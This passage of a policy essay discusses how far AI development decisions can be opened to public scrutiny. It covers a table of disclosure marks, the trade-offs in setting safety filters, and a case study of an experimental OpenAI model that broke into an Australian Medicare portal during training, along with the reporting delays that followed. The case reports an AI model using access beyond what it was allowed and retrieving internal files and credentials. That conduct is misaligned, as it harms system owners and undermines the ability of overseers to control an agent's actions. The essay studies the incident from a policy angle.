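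The weakness, as with any outside reviewer, is that members must trust the expert instead of the developer, and they may have few experts to choose from. The French commission found that independent specialists in nuclear energy were scarce, and independent AI specialists are scarce too. An assembly could appoint two experts who disagree about AI risk. If both said that nothing in the withheld material should change the verdict, members would have good reason to believe them. If they disagreed on that question, the assembly would at least know that the missing information mattered. Developers or governments could still block the arrangement by refusing access, as the French minister did.

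The easiest remedy is to give citizens the right to record that information was missing, because this requires no disclosure. The CNDP's promise to explain partial answers was a version of it. An assembly could also make its verdict conditional, for example by approving a model's release only if no withheld test result exceeded the published limit. Someone would still have to check whether the condition held, and a government that wanted the release could treat the approval as unconditional. Members might also cite missing information to avoid a hard decision when they knew enough to make it.

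Members can use the right only for omissions they know about. Participants in the French debate learned of the aircraft document because campaigners pointed it out. An AI assembly could not count on campaigners to do this, so the developer would have to give it a list of everything withheld and the public rule that justified each omission, and face a penalty for leaving anything off. Some entries would have to be vague, because even the title of a test can suggest what a model can do.

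## Which AI decisions can be opened to the public

An assembly with a full list of withheld items still has to work out which questions it can settle without them. It helps to sort decisions instead of documents. If a developer treats its safety report as a single item, one dangerous page is a reason to withhold or heavily redact the whole report. But when people start from a decision, such as where to set a risk limit, that page matters only if they need it to decide.

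### Five questions and ten decisions

Anyone sorting a decision can ask:

1. What must the public know to judge it?
2. Which of the four reasons for withholding applies: danger to others, the security of the developer's own systems, commercial value or embarrassment?
3. Can the developer publish the result without the method?
4. Who outside the organisation checks what it withholds?
5. When does the secrecy end?

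A company should decide what the public must know before it decides what to withhold. Companies usually remove whatever they consider sensitive and publish the rest, which can leave readers with many facts but none of the ones they need. If embarrassment is the only reason for withholding a finding, the company should publish it. The risk of spoiling a test by publishing its questions fits none of the four reasons for secrecy neatly, but it belongs with danger to others, because a dangerous model that has seen the questions could pass.

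Each decision is marked "open", "open in summary" or "restricted". For an open decision, the public can see nearly all the relevant information. For one that is open in summary, people can judge from published results while an outside reviewer reads the rest. For a restricted decision, a useful account of the result would reveal the method, so the public gets the rule behind the secrecy and a reviewer's conclusion. The marks describe only what people can know, so a chief executive could still make an open decision alone. These categories are this reference's own, and no legislature or regulator has adopted them.

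| Decision | Mark | What the public needs to know | What to withhold, and why | Who checks, and until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of risk | Open | The harms counted, the limit, who bears the risk and who benefits | Nothing, because a limit gives an attacker almost no help | Anyone can check |
| Pace of development | Open in summary | How fast abilities and safeguards are improving, and what a delay would cost | Training methods and research plans, which have commercial value and could help others build dangerous models | Embedded evaluators, until other developers catch up |
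| Rules for model behaviour | Open | The rules, and which one prevails when two conflict | Only worked examples that contain dangerous answers | Anyone can check the rules, and a regulator reads the examples |
| Criteria for release | Open | The limits, who applies them, how long a review takes and how to appeal | Nothing, because the criteria do not include the test questions | Anyone can check |
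| Release of weights | Open in summary | What a modified copy could do, how soon other open models will match it and who would gain | Transcripts of dangerous tests, which could endanger others | A regulator, before release and until open models match it |
| Design of tests | Open in summary | The harm in question, the number of questions, who wrote them and how testers marked the answers | Hazardous questions and answers, which could endanger others, and unused questions, which publication would spoil | Outside testers, until the test retires, or longer for hazardous questions |
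| Test results | Open in summary | Scores, margins of error and whether the model crossed a limit | Passages of transcripts that would help an attacker | A regulator and vetted researchers, until ordinary models can do as much |
| Safeguard settings | Open in summary | How many dangerous requests get through, and how many harmless ones the model refuses | Exact filter settings and known gaps, which would help people evade them | Outside testers, until the developer replaces the settings |
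| Protection of weights | Restricted | The security standard the developer claims to meet, and whether anyone has stolen a model | The layout of the defences and their weaknesses, which would help a thief | An auditor who can attack the defences, until the developer replaces them |
| Incident reports | Open in summary | What happened, whom it affected, and how long the developer took to notice and to tell them | The way in, which others could use | The victim and a national cybersecurity agency, until the victim has closed the hole |

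Weight protection is the only restricted row, because an assurance that the weights are secure is hard to trust without details that would also help a thief. The public can still learn that a theft has happened without learning how.

There is already wide agreement about the decisions in the open rows. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a House of Commons committee concluded that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must determine what risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The committee also said the public is entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. It had found that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. According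 to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, another parliamentary committee, on human rights, recommended in September 2026 banning certain uses of AI and the development of some very powerful systems, with the details to follow a public consultation. OpenAI has also argued for democratically accountable standards and for rules on when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation*.

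These proposals allow public participation but do not guarantee it. The Commons committee gives the decision to ministers, and a consultation may change nothing. But a minister who excluded citizens from a decision on acceptable risk could not plausibly justify this by citing hazardous information.

### Three contested rows

People can judge whether AI development should slow down without knowing how anyone trains a model, but they need some idea of how close the danger is. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the AI Security Institute thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. The same day Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying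 the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. To judge whether six weeks was long enough, citizens would need to know what the company was trying to fix and what result would end the delay, and the company could disclose both without revealing a training method.

Campaigners for public deliberation would object that a summary lets the evaluators choose the facts, and would want an assembly to say which facts it needs. Safety strategists would object to publishing how close a laboratory is to a dangerous ability, because the news alone could lead rivals to pursue it too. They might accept a broad range or a delayed figure. Kokotajlo would mark this row open and publish the best internal scores on every important measure, since a company could pull far ahead between two summaries. Supporters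 of tiered access would keep the row's mark but let more people see the details. The Chinese government is unlikely to slow its own companies because of a summary written for Americans, so its experts would need to see more.

Kokotajlo's objection is the most serious because it concerns timing. If AI systems begin to automate much of the research, quarterly summaries could be out of date. Developers could reduce the problem by reporting whenever an internal model reaches an agreed score, as well as at fixed intervals.

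The public can judge the trade-off involved in setting an AI model's safeguards without knowing how those safeguards work. Suppose people send a model a million biology questions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. A strict filter refuses 95 of the dangerous questions and 20,000 harmless ones. A looser filter refuses 80 dangerous questions and 2,000 harmless ones. The strict filter therefore stops 15 more dangerous questions but also refuses 18,000 more harmless ones from students, doctors and curious people, or 1,200 for each additional dangerous question it stops.

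Strategists would worry about publishing even these figures. If the strict filter misses 5 per cent of dangerous questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries twenty times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Publishing the rate could encourage such persistence, though a developer can close the account of someone who keeps trying. Strategists might prefer to publish only that the filter stops more than nine in ten dangerous questions. That would hide much of the difference from an assembly choosing between 92 and 99 per cent, although a filter at the lower figure lets through eight times as many dangerous questions.

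Campaigners for openness would say that the real decision is the earlier one about what counts as a dangerous question, and would ask to see examples of harmless questions that the model refused. Supporters of tiered access would mostly argue about which researchers may see the exact settings. Those who fear secret development would point out that the settings customers encounter may not apply inside the company. Developers often test models without their usual safeguards, so figures for the public version are weak evidence of the risk from internal ones. This last objection justifies adding separate figures for internal models to the row.

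Incident reports are hard to classify as open or secret because the right answer changes once the victim has fixed the flaw that let the intruder in. Strategists would tell the victim first and the public after the fix. Campaigners for openness would reply that people whose data may be at risk should not have to wait for a company to finish investigating. Kokotajlo's side would want reports of accidents that harmed nobody outside the laboratory, since these may give the earliest warning of a loss of control. Under tiered access, each audience would get its report at a different time, and the dispute would be about how long each could reasonably wait.

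### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government system in June 2026 shows how much the timing matters. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), an experimental model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions during internal training and evaluation. The model, which lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregated figures from the national health insurance system, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

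The access took place on 18 June American time, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after the Hugging Face break-in prompted a review of earlier activity. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, usually counted as 84 days after the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, and a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October.

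| Date in 2026 | What the agency could have learned | What the government could have learned | What the public could have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June, access | If OpenAI had had a working alarm, within about two days: a model had got in through the public reporting page | The same warning, through its cybersecurity agency | That the portal was closed because of a security problem |
| 12 August at the latest, discovery | The date, the affected page, the way in and the files known so far, all marked provisional | That an AI model had entered a federal system and that OpenAI was still checking others | After the repair, what had happened, what kind of data was involved and what remained unknown |
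| 10 September, notice | The contents of the email, with a telephone call to make sure someone read it | The same facts on the same day, in a direct call to ministers and senior cybersecurity officials | A short joint statement as soon as the agency had closed the hole |
| 24 September, prime minister's disclosure | OpenAI's full technical evidence | OpenAI's findings on each of the other Australian sites | The breach, the delays on both sides, and a warning that the findings on other sites were provisional |
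| 6 October, hearing | Any corrections to the original notice | The same corrections, and details of any further incidents | A complete chronology, the corrections and the company's new rules for reporting |

In June nobody was able to warn anyone about the breach. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency. He also told MPs that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to a different hack within 48 hours, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. With such an alarm in June, Services Australia could have closed the portal almost twelve weeks earlier.

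By the official dates, the public waited 98 days to learn of the breach. For the first 55, OpenAI had no record of it. For the next 29, OpenAI knew and did not tell the agency, and for the last 14, the agency had the notice but the public did not. A legal reporting deadline for companies would shorten only the 29 days. Better monitoring would shorten the 55, and the government could shorten the 14 by itself.

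OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first has some merit, since a hasty notice can cause needless alarm and misdirect investigators, but 29 days of checking did not make the notice accurate. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, the company's public statement, as summarised by IT-Online, listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A provisional notice in August, followed by corrections, would probably have been no less accurate.

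The delay also protected nobody from attackers. While OpenAI checked its facts, the agency that owned the portal did not know about a security hole that someone else might have found. The danger to others was a good reason to keep the hole secret from the public until the agency had closed it, but it was an equally good reason to tell the agency immediately.

OpenAI made matters worse by sending its email, at 2.42 in the morning, to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agency's security staff found it in a daily check the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, that same day. The prime minister's office learned of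 the matter nine days after the email, and the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that relays reporting by the Guardian.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI's staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That explains the email, but the company had other ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. If Altman did not yet know of the breach, the company's staff had not reported it high enough.

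Albanese's disclosure on 24 September gave the public the essential facts, including the dates, the kind of data and the names of three other sites the models might have accessed. Marles said the activity on those three sites appeared "entirely normal" and that the models saw only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which apologised for the breach and its handling. According to IT-Online's summary of that statement, models had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and a New South Wales crime statistics tool had returned internal settings and logs. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible. Marles could have avoided the contradiction by saying the findings were provisional.

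Each correction to partial information gives people another reason to doubt the next statement. Officials can reduce this doubt by separating what they know from what they are still checking. Kwon drew the same lesson about notifying victims, telling the hearing that OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) adds that the company promised immediate notice with regular updates, and was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025 for other breaches. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the hearing that his company would notify Australia "within a matter of days, or sooner", and that it had looked for similar breaches in Australia and found none.

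The government released almost 100 pages of its own emails and text messages on 23 November, at a senator's request. They showed that officials had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, and confirmed that several senior offices had waited nine days for the news. If the government had released the messages before 6 October, the committee could have used them to question officials about their part of the delay. Ministers had already published OpenAI's email by then, so keeping the method of the breach secret was no longer a reason to withhold the other messages.

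### Australia's plans for mandatory reporting

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require developers of frontier models to notify it "rapidly" of incidents, under a new regulator with the power to impose large penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists other proposed duties for the companies, including allowing independent evaluation and publishing safety frameworks. Parliament is to consider the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

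The government has not settled what counts as an incident or how quickly a company must report one. A 72-hour limit, as in New York's law, would have brought the Medicare notice forward by about 26 days if the reporting period had started on 12 August. California's 15-day limit would have brought it forward by about two weeks, but the breach would probably not have met the state's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. If the reporting period starts only when a company has confirmed the facts, the company can delay it by taking longer to confirm them. The duty to report would be harder to avoid if it began when staff had good reason to suspect unauthorised access.

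A low reporting threshold would produce many reports. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and Information Age reported that it was spending over half a million US dollars a day to search its records for other incidents. An agency that checks its inbox once a day could easily miss a serious notice among the trivial ones. One solution would be for companies to tell each victim immediately, however small the incident, and send the regulator a regular list, with urgent calls only for cases that meet a higher threshold. The public could see the list too, once the vulnerabilities were fixed.

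Penalties also give companies a reason not to report breaches that nobody else would notice. A joint parliamentary committee proposed a partial solution in its final report. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not use the information in a compulsory report to impose penalties, but they could investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. This would have been less effective in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's notice may have been the only clue to the breach, because a regulator that had to ignore the notice would have had little to investigate. Protection would be easier to justify if a company lost it by reporting late, so that a delay like OpenAI's 29 days could lead to penalties.

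On 10 November the government published the 18 recommendations from its own inquiry into the breach. It accepted all of them but has withheld the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese suggested this was for national security. This is plausible, since an account of how an outsider got into one old government system might help someone get into another. But HeadTopics says that journalists had no chance to study the recommendations before they questioned Albanese. Marles also cited the withheld report as evidence that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", which the public cannot check from the recommendations alone. A parliamentary committee could read the full report and say whether it supports him, and the government could publish the rest once it had fixed the weaknesses.

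### Setting a limit on biological risk

Suppose a country wants to decide how much biological risk from AI it will tolerate. An assembly of 100 people chosen by lot recommends a limit, ministers adopt it or explain why not, and a regulator applies it. The assembly first chooses which harm to count, an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It then hears about the drawbacks of a strict limit, such as scientists losing access to models that help them design vaccines. It recommends that AI add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack.

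Specialists then have to find out whether a model meets the limit. They can make a simple estimate by multiplying the number of serious attempts each year, the share of attackers who get past the model's safeguards, and how much the model raises their chance of success. If there are two attempts a year, 10 per cent of attackers get past the safeguards and the model raises their chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the added risk is 2 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. The developer would have to strengthen the safeguards until no more than 5 per cent got past them.

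The assembly has to say whether its limit applies to each model or to all models together, a choice it might have overlooked. An attacker who fails with one model can try another. If ten equally capable models each stop 95 per cent of attackers, and their failures are independent, about 40 per cent of attackers will get past at least one. The added risk is then about 1 in 1,250, eight times the limit, although each model meets the limit on its own. Applying the limit to all models together would protect people better, but one developer's right to release a model would then depend on its competitors' safeguards.

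The public could see the limit, the formula, a range for each of the three figures and whether each model passed. The regulator would withhold the stage of the work where a model helps most, the test transcripts and intelligence about particular would-be attackers. These details affect whether a model meets the limit, but have little effect on where the limit should be. Ministers who rejected the assembly's figure would therefore have to give public reasons for their decision. Independent experts with access to the withheld material would check the estimates.

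The estimates would be very uncertain, because nobody knows how many people will attempt such an attack, and the 2025 laboratory trial of novices did not settle how much AI helps them. With ten attempts a year instead of two, the developer would have to stop 99 per cent of attackers instead of 95. The assembly should therefore decide in advance whether the regulator must use the most likely figure or a cautious one. Using the most likely figure leaves the public bearing the risk that the experts are wrong, while using a cautious one may force developers to hold back safe models and delay treatments those models could have helped to find.
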